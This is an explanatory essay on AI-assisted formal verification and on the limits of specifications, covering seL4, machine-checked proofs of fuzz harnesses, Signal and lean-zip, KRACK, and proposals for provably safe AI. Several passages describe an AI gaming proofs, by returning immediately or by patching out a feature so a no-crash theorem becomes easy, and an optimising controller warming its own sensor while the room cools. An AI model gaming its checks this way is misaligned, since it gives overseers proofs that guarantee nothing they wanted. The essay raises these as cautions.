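seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may communicate. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code does what its specification requires. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

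The specification took far less effort, about four person-months according to Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). It was about 4,900 lines long and described what each kernel operation does. The team also spent about two person-years on a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which they used to work out the kernel's design.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that seL4 took "years of expert work on specification before a single proof mattered". That fits Klein and colleagues' figures only if the prototype counts as specification work. At least part of it probably should count, since someone has to decide what a kernel operation should do before anyone can specify it formally.

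These figures help explain how specification can become the bottleneck without getting any harder. If the seL4 proof had taken one-sixtieth of the effort, it would have taken four person-months, the same as the specification. The total for the two would have fallen from 244 person-months to 8, and the specification's share would have risen from under 2% to half, although writing it took just as long. If the prototype counts as specification, cutting the proof effort to about a ninth would be enough to make the two equal.

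Proofs also need upkeep. The seL4 team had to structure their proof so that code changes would not break too much of it, a discipline they called proof engineering. ImperialViolet (2026), a blog whose author built a decompressor in Lean to try this out, suggests that language models could make the discipline much less important. Lean accepts any valid proof of a theorem, so a model can replace a broken one. The author's tests were limited, and someone would still have to update the specification if the software's intended behavior changed.

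### How far proof costs have fallen

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proof. With five attempts on most tasks, models succeeded on 27% of the Lean tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 82% of the Dafny tasks. Dafny and Verus have automatic solvers that fill in many proof steps, whereas a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of the argument. More than 60% of the Lean tasks also came from a collection with no Dafny or Verus version, so the success rates are not directly comparable across languages.

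The success rate on the easier task of proving existing Dafny code had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well in Ma and colleagues' tests, so small Dafny programs leave little room for improvement.

The vericoding benchmark supplies the specifications, so its scores don't measure the work of writing them. Adding a plain-English description of each task made no significant difference to the results. A program passes if it meets the formal specification, so the score doesn't reward a model for learning what else the author wanted. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the specifications they had translated between languages, they found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy.

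Models at first needed close supervision on more demanding proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an early account of Claude Code, reports that the agent could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to act as its project manager.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives a reason to expect proofs to quickly become easier to produce. If a model invents a bad proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again, so the model's mistakes waste only computing time. Specifications have no such checker, so even if a model generates a thousand of them, somebody or something still has to decide which one matches the request.

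### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

The largest recent project avoided most of that decision by reusing tests that people had already written. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs open-source libraries on huge numbers of generated inputs and reports any crash. For each library, programmers write small test programs called harnesses, which take a string of bytes and pass it to some of the library's functions. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had turned many of these tests into proofs. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

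The theorem concerns the compiled program, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. Let B be the machine code for a harness together with the library it tests, and let d be an input. The theorem has roughly this form:

for every d, if |d| < 64 MB, then B exits normally on d.

Here |d| is the length of d, and "exits normally" means the program finishes without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. In Hoare's notation the statement is {|d| < 64 MB} B {normal exit}, read as total correctness because a program stuck in an endless loop never exits. To make the statement precise, the researchers also need a model of the machine that defines what each instruction does and how Linux responds to system calls. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

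A fuzzer could never test every input shorter than 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 of them, and even a fuzzer that has run for years has tried almost none.

Assertions in the harness can make the no-crash theorem stronger than it looks. If a harness compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original, the theorem guarantees that no input under 64 MB comes back damaged. The harness's author has already written the interesting part of the specification as an ordinary line of test code.

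Anthropic's team proved the property for 239 harnesses across 123 libraries in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs come to about 180 million lines, or 900 times the length of seL4's. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Machine-written proofs about machine code are probably much wordier than an expert's, so the line counts reflect the models' capacity more than the difficulty of what they proved.

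Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Every library had to meet the same requirement, so nobody had to write a separate specification for each one. But the people who wrote the harnesses had already done some of the specification work by choosing which functions to test, in what order to call them and what to assert about the results. Someone would have to make those choices for a library with no harness.

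The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor. Most servers and laptops use x86 or Arm processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code.
- It covers only inputs under 64 MB and only the functions that a harness calls.
- It covers programs that run in a single thread and carry all their libraries with them, so faults that arise between threads or while loading shared libraries are outside it.
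- It assumes that Linux and the hardware behave as the model describes, with a fixed amount of memory.

Other researchers are already working to overcome the restriction to RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete 64-bit x86 program running as a Linux process. Zellic and V12 combined frontier models with expert guidance, and believe the proof is the first of its kind to be published. The x86 instruction set is notably harder to model than RISC-V's, so the extra work goes into describing the hardware.

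A model writing a library from scratch could very easily game a no-crash property, because a function that ignores its input and returns immediately never crashes. This matters much less for existing libraries, because people wrote them to do a job and others depend on the results. It does matter for repairs, because a patch that disabled a troublesome feature would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would not show that the feature was gone. There is no report that Claude did this. The material Anthropic is publishing includes the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and this concern does not apply to those.

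### A longer specification for Signal

A messaging program's specification has to describe the protections users expect, which takes more than a sentence. A program that sent every message unencrypted could still satisfy a specification that only ruled out crashes.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that agents from its AlphaProof Code system had verified the core cryptographic protections in Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, put the proof at over three million lines of Lean. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the study generated about 6.5 million, so the figures may count different things. Like Anthropic's proofs, this one goes down to machine instructions, which is useful because a coding error can undo the security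 of a sound design.

The proof rests on about 26,000 trusted lines, and the proof kernel cannot check whether they match what people intended. By the larger count, there are about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, so a reviewer has far less to read than the full proof. But 26,000 lines is still three times the length of seL4's C code. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take 130 hours, and a mistake in a definition is much harder to spot than a typing error.

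The verified program is also only a harness that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages, so the proof covers neither all of Signal's library nor the app around it. As with the fuzz tests, someone had to choose what the harness would do, and that choice limited what the proof guarantees.

### lean-zip and the faults outside its proof

lean-zip, the compression library written in Lean, has one of the shortest useful specifications of any verified program. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, built it with Claude Code between February and April 2026, in about 660 sessions according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*. Its central theorem states that for all data under 1 GiB and every compression level,

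decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

A reader needs almost no background to check this against intent, because it relies only on equality between two strings of bytes, not on a special definition of correctness. It is also hard to game where it matters most, which is in preserving data. An agent trying to make the library faster cannot discard inconvenient data, as the Berkeley database did, because some input would then not be recovered. The agent could still compress badly or use a private file format, but a benchmark and a few files from other compression programs would expose either problem.

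In April, kirancodes's experiment in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* ran the library on more than 105 million generated inputs and found two faults. kirancodes had first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up looking for bugs in code it knew was verified. Both faults were outside what the proof covered, for different reasons.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file, and the code tried to allocate that much memory without checking whether the archive was large enough to contain the file. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes could therefore crash the program. The ordinary unzip program checks for this. The specification lacked the requirement that a compressed file can't be larger than the archive containing it, which would have been easy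 to state.

The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but its 64-bit arithmetic wraps round to zero after 2^64 − 1. If a program asked for the largest possible n, the runtime computed

(2^64 − 1 + 24) mod 2^64 = 23,

and so reserved 23 bytes for a caller that expected to write about 18 quintillion. The mistake resembles the one in Java's binary search. Specifying lean-zip more carefully would not have helped, because every proof about a running Lean program assumes that the runtime works.

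An earlier study, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), found faults in similar places. It reported 16 bugs in IronFleet and two other verified systems. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications, and one of these was that IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. The other two were in the verification tools. The study found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

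kirancodes mentions a third example, the C compiler CompCert. Researchers who tested it with random programs in 2011 found faults in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations. So the proofs have held up well in all three cases. The developers' harder decision was how much of the system to specify at all, and the usual place to stop was where the program meets files, networks and other people's code.

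Users may not know where that boundary lies. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), by the security company Symbolic Software, describes five vulnerabilities the company reported in cryptographic libraries made by Cryspen, which markets its code as verified. Symbolic Software also accuses Cryspen of closing its proposed fixes and blocking its account. This is one side of a bitter dispute, and Cryspen answered with a post about the strengths and limits of formal verification. But the two companies clearly understood the word "verified" on a library differently.

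### Specifications that already exist

Developers can sometimes take a specification from outside the project. OpenNET reports that Anthropic's team also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows RFC 1950, the format's published standard. Engineers had already debated that standard and built compatible programs from it for decades. Someone still has to translate it into Rocq, but it already contains the main decisions about what the code should do.

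Such references are especially common in cryptography, because most of its routines compute a mathematical function that can be defined in a few lines. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe how their company, Runtime Verification, verifies code for the Ethereum Foundation. Tools translate the production code from Rust into Lean by fixed rules. Shared libraries supply the mathematical definitions, and AI provers from two other companies prove that the code matches them. A better prover can replace the current ones without anyone reviewing the definitions again.

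Axiom, another verification company, likewise takes some of its specifications from an independent authoritative source. Its example is a flaw in Orchard, a cryptographic system launched in 2022, that went undetected through four years of testing and audits until one of Anthropic's models found it. An outside reference also protects against gaming, because the model that writes the code can't influence the definition it must match, and the people who wrote the definition weren't trying to make the proof easy.

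When there is no published standard, an existing program can serve as the reference. Python's manual leaves many unusual cases open, and in practice the language is whatever the standard interpreter, CPython, does. Anthropic's team generated an interpreter for part of Python and proved in Verus that it follows a formal description of the language. They also ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the remaining 850 or so were all known edge cases.

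In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy CPython itself into Lean, function by function. The agents run each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they try to prove anything about it, and a second agent has to approve the result. By November the project had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and contained 613,318 lines of Lean and 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

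Agents did most of the modelling here as well as the proving, which suggests that people don't have to do all the work the provers leave over. The agents could do the modelling because they could test the result against CPython. If a copy gives a different answer from CPython, the copy is wrong, and no one has to consult a user.

The method can't be used to determine what Python *should* do, though, since a perfect copy also reproduces CPython's mistakes. The project has produced 418 bug reports. About 55 describe ways that ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory, and these are clearly bugs. For some of the milder ones, CPython's developers may have to decide whether the behaviour is a bug.

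Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what, combines a short theorem with a model of this kind. The theorem is that if Cedar's checker accepts a rule, evaluating the rule gives either true or false. It applies to the model, a version of Cedar written in Lean that de Moura puts at about a tenth of the size of the production Rust code. Every night, around 100 million random tests compare the two versions, and Amazon does not release Cedar unless the model, proofs and tests are up to date. Otherwise, the theorem could remain true of a model that no longer resembled the product.

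### Has the work moved to specification?

Tolmach and Klaus, who work at Runtime Verification, write that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their example is a queue that several threads share. Before proving anything, its developers have to decide whether they care about memory safety, the order of items or a guarantee that some thread always makes progress. They also have to decide whether the computer can run out of memory and which operations can be interrupted. A prover can't make these choices for them, and a valid proof of the wrong property doesn't help them.

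Tolmach and Klaus's company sells this kind of expertise, so they benefit if it stays scarce. But others in different positions have reached similar views, including Lahiri and even de Moura, who would benefit if Lean's proofs were the most important part. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people used to ask him how to prove something about a program, and now ask what they could prove about it.

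Galois, by contrast, calls proof the most difficult and time-consuming part of verification in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, and expects AI to automate it. The two views are compatible. Based on the seL4 figures, proof was the slow part, and removing it would greatly reduce the total effort of verification, even though most of the remaining work would be specification and design.

Anthropic's libraries are the best evidence against the stronger claim that specification now limits how much software anyone can verify. One property covered 123 libraries, and most of it can be stated in a sentence. If specification were always the bottleneck, a project of that size would have needed many people to write requirements.

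The property avoids the problem partly because it is weaker. The proof for libexpat guarantees that the tested functions won't crash on any XML file under the size limit, but not that they read the file correctly. Not crashing still matters a great deal for security, since attackers have long relied on memory errors in this kind of library, but it is a small part of what someone wants if their program needs the right answer.

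Even a modest requirement can be useful before any code exists. The developers of the Monad blockchain had a written design for a rule meant to ensure that people who send transactions can pay the fees. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how they tried to prove in Rocq that the rule works and found a mistake in the design within a few weeks, before anyone had implemented it. The requirement was short even though the design that had to satisfy it was subtle. Once they had a correct design, they proved that the C++ function matched their model of it.

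### Software that has short specifications

A short property helps most when people can recognise it as something they want, it applies to many programs, and a useless program can't easily satisfy it. No-crash properties don't meet the last condition, so they suit existing code better than new code. The table lists some kinds of software that have useful short properties, and what each property leaves unspecified.

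| Software | Short property | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries in C and other languages that allow memory errors | No input causes a crash or memory error | Whether the results are right |
| Compressors and file encoders | Decoding returns the original | Size, speed and compatibility |
| A faster version of an existing program | Both versions give the same results | Whether the old results were right |
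| Cryptographic routines | The code computes the published function | Whether other code uses the routine safely |
| Checkers for rules and types | Whatever the checker accepts will not fail in certain ways | Whether the rules are the ones their author needed |
| Payment systems | Every accepted transaction can pay its fee | Who should be allowed to pay whom |

Many other programs depend on software of these kinds, so verifying it would help people who never write a specification. The same is true of programming languages' standard libraries. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes an open campaign in which contributors use several tools to prove that the library is free of certain memory errors. Rust's type system prevents many of these errors but not all, and any that remain could affect every Rust program that uses the code. Here, too, the contributors can reuse a general property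 instead of inventing a new one for each function.

A short property can also depend on a long specification. "Both versions give the same results" is only six words, but it makes the old version part of the specification, including all its bugs. "The code follows the standard" depends on every page of the standard. These properties are easy to state because someone has already written the long part, and in many cases thousands of people have used it and complained about its faults.

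Much everyday software has no existing specification to start from. A payroll program has to apply rules about tax, overtime, sick leave and pensions, and some of these rules exist only in one company's contracts and habits. Proving that the program never crashes would now take fairly little work, but the proof would still hold if the program paid everyone half their wages. To rule that out, someone has to state how much each employee should receive. That specification needs to cover nearly as many cases as the program does, and payroll staff are the people who can tell whether it is right.

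## Requirements about the world outside the program

A payroll program may need a long specification, but most of it concerns numbers that a computer can store. Other programs have to bring about something outside the computer, such as a warm room or a private conversation. A verifier reasons only about the values of variables, and naming a variable `roomTemperature` doesn't change what it can prove. The variable holds whatever number the sensor sent, and the verifier can relate that number to the room's actual temperature only if someone supplies the relation as an assumption.

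### Domain knowledge

In 1997 Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who studied how people work out what software should do, published a scheme that makes such assumptions explicit. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it to students as the Zave–Jackson validation formula:

K, S ⊢ R

The requirement, R, describes the world as the customer wants it to be. The specification, S, limits what the machine does where it meets the world, for instance at its sensors and switches. Domain knowledge, K, consists of facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. R must follow from K and S together. Hoare's rules can establish that a program meets S, but they cannot establish K.

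Take a heater controller. Let t be the temperature of the room in degrees Celsius and s the sensor's reading.

- **R:** if t < 18, the heater is on.
- **S:** if s < 19, the controller's output is on.
- **K:** s is within 1 degree of t, and the heater is on whenever the output is on.

The argument from K and S to R is short:

t < 18 ⇒ s < 19 ⇒ output on ⇒ heater on.

The program can be a single line, `output := (s < 19)`, and one use of the assignment rule proves that it meets S. Suppose someone moves the sensor to a sunny window, where it reads 5 degrees too high. When the room is at 15 degrees, the sensor reads 20 and the heater stays off. The program hasn't changed and its proof is still valid, but K is now false, so R fails.

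An engineer can sometimes rely on a weaker K by requiring more of the machine. With two sensors in different places, S can require the output to be on if *either* reading is below 19. K then needs only one of the sensors to be accurate, so a sensor in the sun does no harm. But a sensor in a cold draught will keep the heater running in a warm room.

K must also be consistent with S. If they contradict each other, every requirement follows from them, just as any program satisfies a contract with an impossible precondition.

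The symbols need meanings too. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary that draws on Zave and Jackson's paper, uses the word *designation* for an informal description of what a formal term refers to in the world. The designation of t might be "the air temperature at desk height in the middle of the room". A proof can't check this description, and someone who imagines a different spot will read the whole argument differently. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, calls prompt engineering a form of requirements engineering. For example, a person who asks a model for "a heater controller" has supplied almost none of K, so the generated code will rest on a guess about where the sensor will be.

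Jackson illustrated the danger with an Airbus A320 that ran off a wet runway in Warsaw in 1993, killing two people. In his simplified account, pilots should be able to use reverse thrust exactly when the plane is moving along the runway. The software allowed it only when the wheels were turning, on the assumption that they turn whenever the plane is moving along the runway. In Warsaw the wheels slid over the water without turning properly, so the software withheld reverse thrust for several seconds. (The real logic also used the load on the landing gear.) The software met its specification, but the assumption about the wheels was false on that runway.

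### KRACK and the proof of WPA2

The false assumption can also be about other software. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 security protocol, the phone and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford published a proof that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack that let someone within radio range decrypt some of the traffic. The attacker never learns the key or impersonates either side in the handshake, so the proved properties still hold during the attack.

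The phone installs the key after it receives the third message, and replies with the fourth. If the fourth doesn't arrive, the access point resends the third. An attacker can force this by blocking the fourth message. A vulnerable phone then installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter.

WPA2 uses the key and the counter to generate a keystream, a string of bits that it combines with the message. Each counter value must therefore occur only once per key. After the reset, the phone encrypts new packets with a keystream it has already used. Write Z for the keystream, P₁ and P₂ for two messages, and ⊕ for the operation that gives 1 where two bits differ. The attacker sees

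C₁ = P₁ ⊕ Z and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ Z,

and combining them cancels the keystream:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂.

If Z is 1011, the messages 0110 and 0011 become 1101 and 1000, and XORing those gives 0101. An attacker who guesses that the first message was 0110, perhaps because it is a routine greeting, can compute 0101 ⊕ 0110 = 0011 and read the second message.

WPA2 was meant to stop outsiders from reading Wi-Fi traffic. A secret key is enough for this only if we also assume that a device never repeats a counter value under the same key. "A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS" covers the agreement on a key but not its installation, and the WPA2 standard's own rules for retransmission made the assumption false.

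A small patch fixed the flaw by stopping a device from reinstalling a key already in use. Formal methods could handle the missing part of the protocol once someone knew to include it. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger built a formal model that included the counters and key installation, and proved that the patched protocol resists such attacks.

### The older dispute over program proofs

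Computer scientists argued about such limits long before models could write proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which they explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and others restate and use the result. The process catches mistakes but takes time. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

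De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would do the same for a program's proof, because such proofs are "long and involved but shallow". They imagined a programmer who puts 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that this message would never appear for real software. They also saw no reason why verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original.

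Both predictions have failed. Claude's proofs about existing C libraries are far longer than the imaginary 20,000 lines, and a small kernel checks them without anyone reading them. Agents also repaired lean-zip's proofs as they changed its code. Part of the social process now applies to the checkers, as people write alternative kernels and look for bugs in them.

Two of De Millo and colleagues' objections do not depend on how much work proofs take. The first is that requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so someone has to take an informal step between them. Zave and Jackson's designations are one place where that step happens. The second is that proving a program matches its specification is valuable only if the two were derived independently. They were thinking of programmers who adjust each to fit the other after a failure. A model that writes both from one prompt is a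 more extreme case.

The paper drew angry replies and had lasting effects. One letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, printed in the same journal in November 1979, separates errors in implementing a specification from errors in the specification itself. According to a retrospective discussion on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), funding for verification fell and students were discouraged from entering the field. The discussion also points out that it is usually clear what a mathematician wants to prove, but hard to state what one wants to prove about a program. The paper still divided people forty years later. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recounts that the editor of a collection of classic papers included it although a valued colleague objected to its tone.

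### Smith on models and Fetzer on machines

In October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States after its radar picked up the rising moon. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that there is no reason to think a proof of the software would have prevented the false alarm. The designers' model of the sky didn't include radar echoes from the moon, so a specification based on that model would have left them out too. The program could have met that specification and still raised the alarm.

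Smith distinguished the relation between a program and its model, which logic and verification deal with, from the relation between the model and the world. He thought there was no theory of how models relate to the world, and that computer scientists should say their proofs show "relative consistency" rather than correctness. A simulation has the same limit, because its designers build it from the same kind of model.

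Adding more detail to the specification helps only up to a point. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use at most 200 watts and cost less than $100 to make. It also shouldn't weigh more than a ton or throw things out at high speed when the door opens, but nobody would think to write that down. The contract can also be too strict, since a working refrigerator will fail the temperature test if its owner runs a toaster inside it. People who read such a contract fill the gaps with common sense, which Smith noted that programs lacked at the time. Current models have a good deal of it, so they can suggest many of the missing conditions, but a verifier still checks only the ones that someone writes down.

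Smith answered that trust in a program comes from its working for a long time in its real setting, and that a proof at best adds to that trust. This approach works for a heater or a refrigerator, but nobody wants a realistic trial of a missile defence system. In a reply to Smith, *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) cites a large published collection of computer failures. Many had mundane causes such as carelessness, while others were subtle enough that only experience revealed them.

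Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, raised a more basic objection to proofs about computers. He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, which we can know about only through observation. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility".

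Ten researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer had attacked a position nobody held. They said verification researchers knew the limits of their proofs and did not promise certainty about hardware. Fetzer answered that Hoare had promised it. Hoare wrote in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" can in principle be deduced from its text.

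Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reviewed the dispute for mathematicians and quoted Hoare without the words about the environment. When a reader, the mathematician Richard Dudley, complained about the omission, Barwise replied that the missing words didn't settle the matter, because "environment" can mean either a physical machine or a mathematical model of one. Fetzer is right if it means a physical machine, while Hoare's claim can be true of a model but is only as useful as the model is accurate.

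Barwise thought both sides were prone to confuse a model with the thing it represents. Proofs about programs are applied mathematics, like predictions of a satellite's orbit, and engineers rely on applied mathematics all the time without claiming certainty. He worried more that a full argument that a system will do its job also needs a model of its environment and its users. Modelling the computer or even the solar system "is a piece of cake" compared with modelling users.

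Paulson (2025) takes a similar view in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary, and the developers of verified systems don't think that. The seL4 team still tests the parts of the kernel that its proof assumes are correct, as well as the kernel's speed and how it works with other software. It also tests verified code to confirm that the interface is what people intended.

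Recent projects have narrowed the gap Fetzer emphasised by proving properties of machine code against detailed models of processors. Smith's objection has lost much less of its force, because a prover, however fast, can't deduce that the moon reflects radar from a model that omits the moon.

### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Some researchers want to use easily produced proofs for requirements much more ambitious than keeping a room warm. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed running powerful AI only if it comes with a proof that it meets human-specified requirements. Computers would run only code that has a valid proof, and tamper-resistant hardware would enforce formal rules about what machines may do. The AI could write both the code and the proofs. Nobody would need to trust the AI, because a simple checker can reject a bad proof.

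David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general scheme with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is K. The safety specification, despite its name, is closer to R than to S, because it concerns the world and not only the machine's own behaviour.

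The scheme allows a guarantee to take the form of a probability. Suppose the proof shows that, if the world model is right, the chance of harm is at most ε. Let δ be the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a hundred, the bound is slightly above 1%, and almost all of it comes from δ. The real risk may be much lower, since a mistaken model doesn't always lead to harm. But a better prover can reduce only ε, and estimating δ requires evidence about the world.

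This is the main complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a long-time maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library. Even with a proof relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather list specific threats and ask whether each could happen. He is more favorable to using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

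### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to start from. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which are very hard to collect. At best, a guarantee would cover a rough approximation over a short time. Dickson also thinks the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require modeling its effects on the human body.

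Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would help formal verification much until it was too late. Part of this objection is now outdated, because AI models have greatly reduced the work needed for some software proofs in only two years. But those proofs depend on models of processors and operating systems, which people designed and documented, and no comparable documentation exists for the human body.

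Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete formal account of the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that each branch of engineering has its own tested models. Engineers have precise rules for designing bridges, for example, and know when those rules apply. One could write the rules in Lean and require a proof that each new design follows them. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the designer, though it wouldn't guarantee that the bridge will stand.

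His answer on DNA was a narrower guarantee. A synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from a reviewing organization, and erase its secret keys if someone tampers with it. The machine then doesn't need to work out whether a sequence is dangerous. This requirement is mostly about data inside the machine, so a proof can cover much more of it. K is also shorter, though it must still include the assumptions that nobody can forge a signature, that the tamper sensors work and that the reviewers sign only safe sequences. The reviewers now make the biological judgement, and they can make mistakes, but no model of the body is necessary.

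Omohundro also argued that theoretical limits on verifying arbitrary programs matter less than they seem, because engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. This argument works well for software. seL4's developers wrote the kernel with its proof in mind, and an agent can choose a simple algorithm when a complicated one is too hard to prove correct. The argument is weaker for systems that must operate among things nobody designed for verification. Proving that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some database elsewhere on the internet would require a model of that database that includes the bug.

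It is also hard to choose how much detail to model. In March 2024 a container ship lost power, struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore and brought it down, killing six people. Proving from basic physics that a ship won't lose power is hopeless, but proving it from a circuit diagram is easy because the power sources in the diagram never fail. A useful model has a level of detail somewhere between the two, which engineers choose partly using their knowledge of past failures. For such cases, Omohundro aims to bound the probability of failure and limit the damage, which safety engineers also try to do without formal proof.

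In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept in the outside world will fall short, and proposes physical limits on what a system can do. These limits also rely on domain knowledge, but usually much less. A thermal fuse that cuts a heater's power at 70 degrees depends on the melting point of a piece of metal, which the controller's software cannot change.

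### What optimisation does to errors in K

If a sensor drifts at random, engineers can estimate how often the controller will act on a wrong reading and plan for it. An optimiser can make the same weakness much more dangerous. Suppose the heater controller also steers warm air through several vents, and a learning system chooses the settings. It must keep s at 19 or above using as little energy as possible. The engineers expect the room to stay at 18 or above, because the sensor has always read within a degree of the room's temperature. But warming the sensor takes less energy than warming the room, so the system may find a vent that blows directly on the sensor and use it to hold the reading at 19 while the room cools to 14.

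Years of measurements would have supported this assumption, because no earlier controller had violated it. But domain knowledge has to hold whatever the machine does, and this assumption held only as long as violating it didn't help a controller meet its specification.

The system doesn't need to understand what it is doing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an experiment in which an evolutionary search designed electronic circuits that were supposed to generate a steady oscillation. Some of the circuits worked as radios, using the circuit board's wiring as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, which they then amplified. The researchers hadn't thought of the computers as part of the environment, but the search tested physical circuits within range of those signals and kept whatever scored well.

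Even an optimiser that never acts on the world can exploit errors in a model of it. If a model scores 1,000 equally good designs with random errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring design will, on average, look about 3.2 better than it is. A pass-or-fail proof can have a similar effect when cost also matters. If K overstates the strength of one cheap alloy, the cheapest bridge design that passes will probably use a lot of it. Design rules that have worked for human engineers give limited reassurance, because most of those engineers wanted the bridge to stand and added a margin where they felt unsure.

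Attackers deliberately search for false assumptions. Under the rules that KRACK exploited, ordinary radio interference could occasionally make a phone reinstall its key. This was usually harmless because nobody was listening, but an attacker could trigger the reinstallation on demand and record the result.

Optimisation doesn't make every error in K worse. The danger is greatest when a system can act on the things its proof assumes and scores better when those assumptions are false. Optimisation has no special tendency to find a fault that its choices can't influence, such as a lightning strike, or one that brings no advantage. A model asked for a faster sorting function relies on assumptions about the processor, but most ways of breaking them would not make the function faster.

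A backup sensor also gives less protection if the controller can save energy by warming both sensors. Two sensors that each have an independent 5% chance of being in a bad place will both be wrong only 0.25% of the time, but the controller's incentive to warm both means their errors are no longer independent. Checking K while the system runs helps more, for instance with a thermometer that the controller can neither read nor reach. De Millo and colleagues warned that designers tend to remove such safeguards once they believe a program is correct. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.
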